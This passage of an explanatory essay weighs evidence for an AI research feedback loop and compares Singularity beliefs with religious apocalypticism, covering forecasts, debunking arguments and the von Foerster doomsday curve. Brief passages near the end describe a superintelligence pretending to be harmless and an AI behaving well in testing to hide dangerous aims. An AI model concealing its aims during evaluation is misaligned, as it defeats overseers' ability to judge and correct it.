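The product of 0.6 and the efficiency return of 1.07 are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement helps while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli considers the long run, as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. The feedback loop could easily be too weak for an intelligence explosion now and become strong enough later.

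### The sceptics' question

The author Ramez Naam titled a September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* If AI writes most of the code at a leading company and makes its staff several times as productive, people outside the company should see much faster progress.

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it covers all developers. Naam tried to convert Anthropic's score for Claude Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump than Anthropic had reported. However, the score he used for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public figure.

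The acceleration is also patchy. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

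The best reply is that even a strong feedback loop would have had little visible effect by September 2026. In March, AI working under high-level supervision did only 1% of Anthropic's research work, and training a large model takes months. People therefore did most of the research behind the models that the public could use in September.

An acceleration limited to programming and mathematics could also be the early stage of a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while little changed in offices and hospitals.

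This reply explains why an explosion might be hard to see, but it isn't evidence that one has begun. It also gets weaker with time. If AI does most of the research at several companies for a year or two and their models still improve at about the same pace, timing will no longer explain the lack of acceleration, and Naam's question will be much harder to answer.

### Results that would count for or against

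Several measurements would help to show whether AI research has entered what Burtsev calls a self-amplifying region.

| Measurement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, after allowing for growth in staff and compute | It rises again with each new generation of models | It levels off while AI takes over more of the work |
| Gain in research productivity per index point, from controlled trials | Well above 15% | Still near 9%, or falling |
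| Efficiency of the software in leading models | It improves faster than research effort grows | It improves more slowly than research effort grows |
| Extra AI researchers sharing a fixed amount of compute | They keep adding to progress | They soon add almost nothing |
| Time between one generation and the next | It keeps getting shorter | It stays at the length of a training run |

The first row matters most because it tests the feedback itself. This feedback is hard to measure because all the inputs to research have been growing at once. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of money, researchers need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

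The fourth row requires randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill proposed, which are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, compute is the bottleneck.

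Good results in every row could still come from a temporary spurt. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and some of those parts may have little room to improve. For example, if the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of what the chips can deliver, AI can at most double its efficiency. Researchers would therefore need to know which parts of the software were improving. Rapid gains in the design of the models would be better evidence than rapid gains in the code that runs them, because model design probably has much more room to improve. Even then, as Ord's argument implies, the measurements would cover only the levels of capability that AI had already reached.

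## Why do scholars of religion compare the Singularity to the apocalypse?

Scholars of religion compare the Singularity to the apocalypse because some writers' promises about it resemble ancient Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. These writers promise that once machines far surpass people, human minds will move into computers, the dead will live again, and intelligence will fill the universe. Kurzweil and Moravec made the best-known of these promises. Scholars of religion have mostly studied the promises and have paid little attention to chips or test scores.

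Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, note that an apocalypse is, strictly speaking, a text that records a divine revelation, although most people use the word to mean the end of the world. Apocalypticism is the belief that a perfected world will soon replace the corrupt present one and transform those who believe. It is a kind of eschatology, or teaching about the end of history and the final state of humanity.

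Two beliefs can have the same structure even if neither came from the other. Showing that one came from the other therefore requires separate evidence, such as what a writer read or believed. Scholars also compare what beliefs do for people, such as easing the fear of death, and the movements that form around those beliefs.

### The promises side by side

The most influential comparison comes from Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same three elements in popular science books about robots and AI.

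| Element | Jewish and Christian texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Revelation: "mourning and crying and pain" fill the present world | Moravec: death is a "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
| A new world | Isaiah: "a new heavens and a new earth" | Moravec: "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought" |
| Purified bodies | Paul: "the dead will be raised imperishable" | Kurzweil: in a virtual environment, "a virtual body will do just fine" |

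According to Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Their remedy is uploading, or copying the information in a brain into a machine that runs the mind as software. Uploaded people would at first have robot bodies and later live in cyberspace. With enough computing power, they could simulate dead people so accurately that the simulations would count as resurrections.

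The order of events is similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates a new one. Moravec expects robots to give people a life of leisure first, and machine minds to spread across the universe later and turn it into a vast thinking computer. Ancient writers were sure of the outcome because they believed God had planned it, while Moravec and Kurzweil are sure because they think evolution leads there. Kurzweil is open about the religious side of his work, which he has called a "spiritual quest".

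Parts of the comparison fit less well. A book excerpt in ThePrint traces the true apocalyptic texts to the periods of Greek and Roman rule over Israel, and describes a world in which good and evil are at war. Moravec's complaint is about memory and lifespan, with no oppressor or wicked people to punish. He also wrote that superintelligence "is not perfection". Other authors on Geraci's list don't share the whole vision. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. But Kurzweil and Moravec predict an end to death, the return of the dead and a transformed universe, all fairly soon, and that combination is specific enough to make the structural comparison strong.

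### Kurzweil and the Rapture

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil with modern evangelical writers. He finds the closest match in Hal Lindsey, whose book *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) claims to find a timetable of coming events in the Bible. Jesus had said that "this generation" would live to see the end. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and concluded that the predicted events could all happen within about forty years of that date.

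In Lindsey's timetable, Christ first lifts all true believers from the earth in the Rapture. Seven years of tribulation follow, then a thousand years of peace, and finally Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads until it saturates all matter. Kurzweil also discusses a speculation that advanced civilisations create new universes and leave this one. This idea reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

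Cole-Turner concludes that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Technology only makes matters worse in Lindsey's account, but it brings about the transformation in Kurzweil's. Lindsey's God has existed from the beginning, whereas Kurzweil expects a godlike intelligence to emerge at the end.

The comparison is between the structures of the two ideas. Cole-Turner suggests, as only one possible explanation, that centuries of religion may have created a culture of "perpetual discontent and expectation". He also notes that predictions with specific dates cause problems when those dates pass. The first Christians expected a general resurrection within a few decades, and later generations had to revise that belief. The forty-year period in Lindsey's prediction ended around 1988. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is forty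 years after the publication of *The Singularity Is Near*.

### A faith that relies on technology

Kurzweil's ideas have a following among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, argues that the movement restates religious hopes in secular terms and treats technology as a means of salvation. She describes one strand of it as "straightforwardly secular" because it promotes better bodies and minds in the near future, through drugs, implants or gene editing. She finds many religious themes in a second strand, which looks forward to immortality in computers.

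She compares transhumanism to a religion partly because it gives its followers a purpose, a story about where history is going and a hope of escaping death. It has no God or prayer, and it relies on technology where believers rely on ritual and moral discipline. She also compares the movement to the small new religions of recent decades, drawing on work by the scholar Amarnath Amarasingam to point out its charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and vision of salvation. It had only about 5,000 members worldwide when she wrote. An essay in The Immanent Frame similarly compares the excitement of the present AI boom to the Second Great Awakening, a wave of Protestant revivals in nineteenth-century America.

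The theologian Michael DeLashmutt uses Paul Tillich's definition of religion as a person's "ultimate concern". In *Immanence for Transcendence*, he argues that technology is the ultimate concern of Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. Kurzweil, for instance, has said that evolution "represents the purpose of life". By Tillich's definition, a person can be religious without believing in anything supernatural, but the definition is broad enough to cover devoted communists too.

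DeLashmutt also distinguishes uploading from the Christian hope of eternal life. Christians believe that Christ defeated death by dying and rising again, so they accept their own deaths as the way to eternal life. Uploading would only postpone death until the machines stopped running. As a Christian theologian, he considers this a failing, though a reader who just wants to live longer may not.

### Did the Singularity come from religion?

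Besides comparing the structure of the two ideas, Geraci says that belief in uploading and superintelligent machines results from "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs" in Western culture. He admits, though, that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted the wish to upload a mind.

Some of the best evidence that the idea of the Singularity descends from religion concerns individual people. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015) describes the work of the historian David Noble, who argued that technology and religion evolved together. Noble found that a longing for disembodied, godlike intelligence, as a step towards personal immortality, had often inspired AI research. He traced such feelings in figures including the logician George Boole and the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. This connects some of the field's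 founders with religious hopes, but a longing for immortality is not specifically apocalyptic.

The religious influence is clearer in Russia. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Orthodox thinker, taught that humanity should unite to raise the dead by scientific means. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that Fedorov's ideas inspired leading Russian space scientists and that the Russian Transhumanist Association adopted his view in its founding declaration. Kurzweil has speculated about using technology to resurrect his own father. His hope is very similar to Fedorov's, but Tirosh-Samuelson says that Kurzweil may not have known Fedorov's theology in any detail.

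Geraci also supports his argument by comparing the West with Japan, where robotics developed alongside Shinto and Buddhism. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When factories began to install robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered them flowers. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, though he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. In these traditions, robots can be sacred without people needing to escape their bodies.

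The Japanese case shows that people can combine religion and robotics in another way. It is weaker evidence about where the Western vision came from, because Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself says the subject needs much more data. The examples also concern how people welcome robots into factories and public life, so they don't show whether Japanese engineers were any less likely to expect AI to improve itself.

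In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist and prominent transhumanist James Hughes (2012) places the Singularity in a much broader history. He argues that people in many cultures have wanted to transform their bodies and societies. Before the Enlightenment, they looked to magical medicine, spiritual practices and millennialism, the expectation of a coming age of perfection. Enlightenment thinkers tried to reach the same goals through science and reason. Hughes finds that since then, technological utopians and religious millennialists have sometimes blended their ideas and often opposed each other violently.

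Such hopes also appear outside Judaism and Christianity. One Buddhist prophecy promises a kingdom without war or want whose people live for 80,000 years. If the wish for a long life in a perfect society is this widespread, Western transhumanists could have come to it without the Book of Revelation. Gregory Jordan, another transhumanist, explains the likeness similarly. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, he attributes it to shared human "ambitions, desires, and longing" and even encourages transhumanists to call their movement a religion. Others reject the label, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes transhumanism as an extension of secular humanism.

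A common human wish explains why people would hope for immortality in any age. It explains less well why Kurzweil expects a turning point at a particular date, followed by the transformation of the whole universe. Geraci's more specific account is still somewhat persuasive on this point. Jordan also argues that believing something is possible and desirable is quite different from having the certainty of faith. This is a fair defence of many transhumanists, but it applies less well to Kurzweil, who presents the outcome as following from a law.

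Hughes accepts that both hopeful and fearful predictions about technology can carry the biases of earlier millennial movements, a warning quoted in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a blog post about one of his essays. These biases may lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe, or to become fatalistic about it.

### Would an upload be the same person?

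Promises of immortality also depend on a theory of personal identity. Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler hold that a person is a pattern of information, and that the body or computer running the pattern is replaceable. Philosophers call this patternism. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues against it in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden and colleagues.

Suppose technicians scan a woman called Anna and run her pattern on two computers. If, as patternists claim, having her pattern makes someone Anna, both copies are Anna. But if each is the same person as Anna, they must be the same person as each other, even though they may be having different experiences. A patternist could reply that neither is Anna and both are mere copies. But then a single upload would be a mere copy too, since leaving the second computer off can't turn the first copy into Anna.

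Some philosophers argue for survival without identity. Derek Parfit argued that what matters to people could continue in a replica, so that dying and being replaced by one would be "about as good as ordinary survival". Accepting this weakens the original promise that Anna herself would live for ever. Proudfoot argues that believers in software immortality rely on faith, much as religious believers do. She also draws on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by adopting beliefs that seem to offer a way past it. This compares the psychological function of the two beliefs, and could explain why both kinds of immortality appeal to people even if neither grew out of the other.

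In a reply printed with her essay, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen agreed about the religious parallels but called the argument about identity nitpicking. He argued that nobody stays exactly the same from childhood to old age, and that continuity connects the stages of a life. A mind that a computer recreated decades after death would lack that continuity, as well as the person's body and surroundings. Someone whose parts doctors gradually replaced with electronics might keep that continuity, so Heylighen allowed for one kind of technological immortality.

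Transhumanist philosophers also disagree about whether uploading would preserve the person. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the cases of bodily transfer that philosophers have long discussed. Patrick Hopkins argues that uploading would not preserve the person at all, and that people who hope for it treat the mind as separate from the body, which is inconsistent with materialism. The New Atlantis reported his argument as bad news from within the movement. Hopkins's argument supports Geraci's observation that Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, although they reject the idea of an immaterial soul.

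### Humanity as midwife

Even if nobody could upload a mind, AI might still have the cosmic role that Kurzweil describes. In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, Dorobantu (2021) examines what he calls the midwife proposal, the idea that the universe is striving to fill itself with intelligence and that humanity's part is to give birth to the machines that can finish the job. Kurzweil expects people to merge with those machines. James Lovelock, known for the Gaia hypothesis that the earth regulates itself like an organism, expected electronic life to replace us, perhaps keeping us like pets.

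Dorobantu, a theologian, compares the midwife proposal with Christian doctrines about the purpose of the universe. Christian thinkers have also given humanity a pivotal role. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, for example, described humankind as "evolution becoming conscious of itself". Dorobantu argues that the similarity is superficial. In the Christian version, God takes part in the process, its purpose is a loving relationship between God and human beings, and nothing more intelligent than humans has to come next. Dorobantu finds the midwife proposal much less satisfying because it doesn't explain why a universe full of intelligence would be worth having.

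That objection may not trouble people who don't think the universe has a purpose, but his other objections don't depend on theology. If the universe favours intelligence, we might expect to see signs of other civilisations, and astronomers have found none. Kurzweil replies that humanity must be the first, though he admits this is improbable. The proposal also assumes that the machines will be conscious, since it would be strange to call the universe awake if the machines filling it felt nothing. And if spreading intelligence were the highest good, people might come to value a human life only for what it contributed to the machines.

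### From paradise to doom

Most of these comparisons concern hopeful predictions. *The AI Apocalypse* extends them to warnings that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Thelot (2026) describes a six-stage pattern in millenarian stories, meaning stories in which a perfect age arrives through catastrophe:

1. The present world is corrupt.
2. A prophet gives warning.
3. A time of trials begins.
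4. Humanity's survival is at stake.
5. A higher power intervenes.
6. A perfect age follows.

In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, a misaligned superintelligence (one that doesn't share human values) threatens everyone, and the researchers who make it safe replace the divine rescuer. Thelot also compares a superintelligence that pretends to be harmless to the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christ defeats at the end.

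Thelot's six stages are too loose to show much, though the comparison with the Antichrist is vivid. His example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, so a warning about a real asteroid could fit most of the pattern. The AI version also combines beliefs from people who disagree. The prophecy of escape from the body comes from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat of extinction comes from the people Thelot calls doomers. Many of the doomers' scenarios end in extinction, with no perfect age afterward. Thelot also asks who would get to enter a technological paradise, which is a political question about who controls AI and who can afford it.

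### Where the feedback loop comes in

Recursive self-improvement plays only a small part in these comparisons. Geraci and Robinson list Good's intelligence explosion among the early ideas behind Apocalyptic AI, but credit Moravec and Kurzweil with giving the movement its main direction. Cole-Turner quotes Good and Vinge on the feedback loop, but he compares Kurzweil's dates and stages with Lindsey's timetable, and nothing in Lindsey's timetable corresponds to a machine that designs a better machine.

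Thelot mentions that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate, but none of the six stages depends on how it does so. DeLashmutt writes that Kurzweil's Singularity will accelerate to "infinite progress", although Kurzweil expected growth rates to stay finite.

Dorobantu separates the two subjects most clearly. He describes Good's feedback loop before he turns to the midwife proposal, and says that machines might outsmart people whether or not they were conscious. He questions whether humanity is heading for a technological singularity, but says Kurzweil's core idea of accelerating progress is "still a valuable observation", even if the pace is slower than Kurzweil thinks. Most of his criticism concerns cosmic purpose.

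The comparison is most relevant to the feedback loop when it concerns inevitability. Geraci points out that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns makes the future seem as certain as a divine plan. Economic models of AI research don't depend on that certainty, since they allow the feedback to fade as well as to produce an explosion.

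## Does resemblance to religion count against the technical claim?

Critics who compare the Singularity to a religion usually mean that people shouldn't believe in it. Their argument may rest on where the idea came from, why people believe it, how similar predictions turned out, or a lack of evidence. An argument that undermines a particular believer's views, or the promise of immortality, may not weaken the claim that AI could compress years of AI progress into months.

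### Where the idea came from

Suppose Geraci is right that belief in superintelligent machines grew out of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Concluding that the belief is therefore false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease shaped Marx's views on alienation, critics of those views still have to find flaws in his reasons.

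Spaceflight is a closer parallel. Fedorov, who wanted science to raise the dead, inspired leading Russian space scientists, and their rockets still reached orbit. Similarly, the speed of AI research depends on factors such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find, regardless of why people first became interested in the question.

### Belief from hope or fear

The origin of a belief can still show that a person has no good reason to hold it. If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, the belief might happen to be true, but the coin would have landed the same way if it were false. Kahane calls a cause like this "off track". A debunking argument needs two premises:

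1. A particular cause explains why the person holds the belief.
2. That cause has no connection with whether the belief is true.

If both premises hold, the person isn't justified in believing the claim. The claim itself could still be true.

The first premise is hard to establish. Every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. A debunking argument works only if the irrelevant cause produced the belief without the evidence playing any part. Someone might start by hoping a claim is true, then look for evidence and find it. Their belief would then rest on the evidence, unless their hope also determined which evidence they accepted.

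Someone who believes in the Singularity only because it promises to bring back a dead parent fits both premises. Kurzweil is a harder case because he hopes to resurrect his father but also has decades of data on computing prices. A debunker would have to show that he would have reached the same conclusion regardless of the data. That is more plausible for his date of 2045, which depends partly on his judgement of what would count as a profound change, than for the price trends.

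The argument is much weaker against researchers who work from measurements, because their methods can produce answers they might not want. Ho and Whitfill published estimates of r both above and below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback loop is probably too weak to sustain itself now. Motives can still affect what gets measured and published, as when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report. This is a good reason to want independent measurements, but it doesn't make the existing ones worthless.

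In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer on people who expect dramatic change, from Kurzweil to AI company executives. DeBoer suggests they ask themselves how much of their outlook comes from a need to believe that their own times are important. That's a fair question to put to anyone, but a shared motive can't explain why two people on his list, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, have disagreed for years about whether a single AI system could race ahead of the rest of the world.

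People can have motives for disbelief too. They may find the prospect frightening, dislike the people who talk about it, or prefer to think that no machine could do their job. Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), mocks the believers as a church, then describes a rival church of "AItheists" who overreact to them. The AItheists insist that computers can never do some particular thing, and they keep changing which thing. If they would say this no matter what machines achieved, a debunking argument works against them as well. Thorstad's doubts come from data on drugs, chips and research effort, so the argument doesn't work against him.

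### Have such prophecies always failed?

In a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, Geraci pointed out that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true and asked why anyone should believe the latest ones. He granted that Kurzweil and Moravec had a better starting point than a prophet, since technological progress can be charted, but he thought their charts left out surprises and economic limits. Kurzweil's team at Google was then working on software that suggested quick replies to emails, and Geraci saw an enormous leap from there to godlike machines.

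The leap to an intelligence explosion looks smaller now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Uploaded minds and resurrected parents are about as far away as they were in 2018, so Geraci's argument against them is still strong.

The perfect record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence against extinction than it seems, because if a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Prophecies of paradise don't have this problem, since people would still be around if one came true.

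Other people argue from a single failed prediction, such as the fear of overpopulation or an old panic about coffee. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, answers that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. A general lesson would require evidence that false alarms are more common than missed dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. It often tells the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but this proves only that experts are sometimes wrong.

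Past cases are excellent evidence when they are similar enough to the new one. Yudkowsky gives an example in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but actually finished one day before. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline. They would have made a better prediction by using their record instead of their plans.

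It is much less clear which record to use for the Singularity. A writer on the rationality forum LessWrong classed it with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Hanson preferred to compare it with earlier jumps in the speed of growth. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extending the pattern, he expected the next economy to double every week or two. Yudkowsky, replying to the LessWrong writer, said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He called the exercise "reference class tennis" and complained that people tend to look for the class that supports what they already think.

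Hanson objected that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion with this one. He thought the useful question was how well grounded each category is. By that standard, apocalypses are a poor match for the feedback loop, because ancient prophets didn't derive their predictions from a measurable mechanism. Earlier cases of self-reinforcing growth and forecasts about AI are both closer matches.

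### How AI forecasts have turned out

Early forecasts about AI were often far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists many of them:

- In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39.
- In 1965, Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.
- In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.
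- In 1988, Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

A site that collects only mistakes can't show how common mistakes are, and the chess prediction came true in the end. Still, these were leading researchers, and people were right to discount the dates they predicted.

More recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. In August 2025, Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.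 In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI had found to one such problem.

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months happened in six to 18. Floridi had warned that people with "abundant financial reasons" to say something is possible are the last ones to ask. Such a motive is a sensible reason to check their forecasts, but over this period the people with the strongest financial motive were closer to the truth than the superforecasters.

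Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in some areas but not others. In a survey examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

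Todd's findings make it hard to dismiss an AI forecast on the grounds that such forecasts always predict progress too early. The findings are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since test scores can exceed expectations when companies spend more or find a better training method. Todd says he erred largely because he doubted that the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

### The population explosion of November 2026

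The date given in a famous prediction about a feedback loop passed last month. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two millennia, and the curve reached infinity on that date.

The mathematician Sarah Hart explains the reasoning behind it in *News just in* (2026). Bacteria with unlimited food double at a constant rate, but people also invent things. A larger population produces more inventions, which let it grow faster still. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that on von Foerster's curve it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. On this curve, the doubling time is always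 roughly half the time left until November 13, 2026. The equation for AI capability with an exponent of 2 has the same singular growth.

Von Foerster didn't take the date seriously. His birthday was 13 November, and von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the population expert Joel Cohen notes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Von Foerster also expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down first, according to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026).

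Shendruk finds that the formula matched the real population until the 1990s, about thirty years after it was published, so the acceleration was real. The formula then failed because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children and the link between invention and population growth broke. One case can't establish how often feedback loops fail, but this one resembles the AI hypothesis much more closely than the Book of Daniel does. It is strong evidence against extending such a curve to infinity, but very little evidence against a period of fast growth. Two thousand years of data also didn't show when the loop would break, so anyone who fits a similar curve to AI progress should expect the same problem.

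### Can anything refute it?

Floridi wrote, "Like all views based on faith, Singularitarianism is irrefutable." He complained that believers choose dates close enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* claims that Yudkowsky will never admit that his predictions of doom were mistaken, however much time passes.

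These complaints are fair when a prediction has no date. No amount of waiting can refute the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen eventually. But the same is true of the claim that engineers will eventually build a cheap fusion power station, and nobody considers that religious. Predictions with dates can be refuted. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed, and the period Vinge gave for his ends in 2030. A critic also can't object that the same prediction is both irrefutable and already refuted.

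Floridi also objects to believers who retreat to conditional claims. He says it may be true that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but it is equally true that we would be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He's right that a conditional gives no reason to expect its condition to come true. In the growth models, however, researchers can estimate the condition, such as whether r is above 1, and have named results that would count against it. Floridi also suspected that believers would find it blasphemous to draw a growth curve that levels off, but Ord's account of an explosion ends with such a curve.

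*Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* makes a more careful version of the charge. Sceptical theists argue that God may have reasons for allowing suffering that humans can't understand, so apparently pointless suffering doesn't count against God's existence. Bostrom similarly argued that an AI might behave well during testing to conceal dangerous aims, so good behaviour wouldn't show that it was safe. If every observation is compatible with danger, it is hard to see what evidence could reassure anyone. The paper treats this as a reason either to reject the position or to worry more. Either way, the difficulty is in judging an AI's aims. Researchers could still measure how fast AI was improving, even if an AI hid its aims.

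### Is it a myth because it lacks evidence?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that belief in superhuman AI depends on five assumptions that have no evidence. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, counters each with a claim he thinks has more support. Most of the assumptions are much stronger than a burst of fast AI progress requires.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim | Does a burst of AI progress require the assumption? |
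|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, exponentially | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No, but AI has to get better at AI research |
| AI will have general-purpose intelligence like ours | Neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds | No, narrower research skills could be enough |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit any imitation of human thought | No, AI can work differently from a brain |
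| Intelligence can expand without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite | No, but the limits can't be too close |
| Superintelligence can solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | No, but AI research can't depend too heavily on slow experiments |

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton CITP's blog, observes that superintelligence could still be possible even if all five assumptions were false, because it would only have to outperform people. It also rejects the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball requires running, throwing and hitting, but a professional is plainly better at it than an amateur because he is better at all three. One reader objected that we understand a baseball player's skills much better than we understand the components of intelligence.

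Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. He thinks inventing better minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. AI research also slows down when compute for experiments runs short, though it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

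Kelly's claim about the evidence has not held up well. He found "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially by any measure, and reported that Kurzweil had told him each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. METR's time horizon has doubled regularly, which is the kind of growth Kelly said he couldn't find, although it doesn't measure intelligence as such.

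Kelly concluded that an idea without evidence is "more akin to a religious belief", and compared it to cargo cults, in which Pacific islanders prayed for wartime planes to return with more goods. This doesn't follow, because a hypothesis without evidence is speculation, and whether someone holds it religiously depends on how they respond to new evidence. Kelly allowed that he could be wrong and put the chance of superhuman AI above zero, like the chance of an asteroid strike, which people don't generally call a myth. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Even if that is so, a machine wouldn't need to do everything to speed up AI research.

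### How much should the likeness count?

Resemblance to religion could still be weak evidence against the claim. If a belief is false, something other than the facts must explain its popularity, and hope of salvation is a good candidate. However, people would probably describe a real upheaval in religious terms too, so we should expect some resemblance whether or not the claim is true.

We can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much the resemblance to religion should count against the claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and that we would expect the resemblance 60% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it's false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true, and 60 of those would resemble religion. Of the 900 false ones, 720 would. A claim that resembles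 religion would therefore have a 60 in 780 chance of being true, or about 8%.

Now suppose researchers find direct evidence, such as a speed-up in AI research, that has a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Such evidence would appear for 36 of the 60 true claims and 144 of the 720 false ones, which raises the probability that the claim is true to 36 out of 180, or 20%. Without the resemblance to religion, the same evidence would have raised it to 25%.

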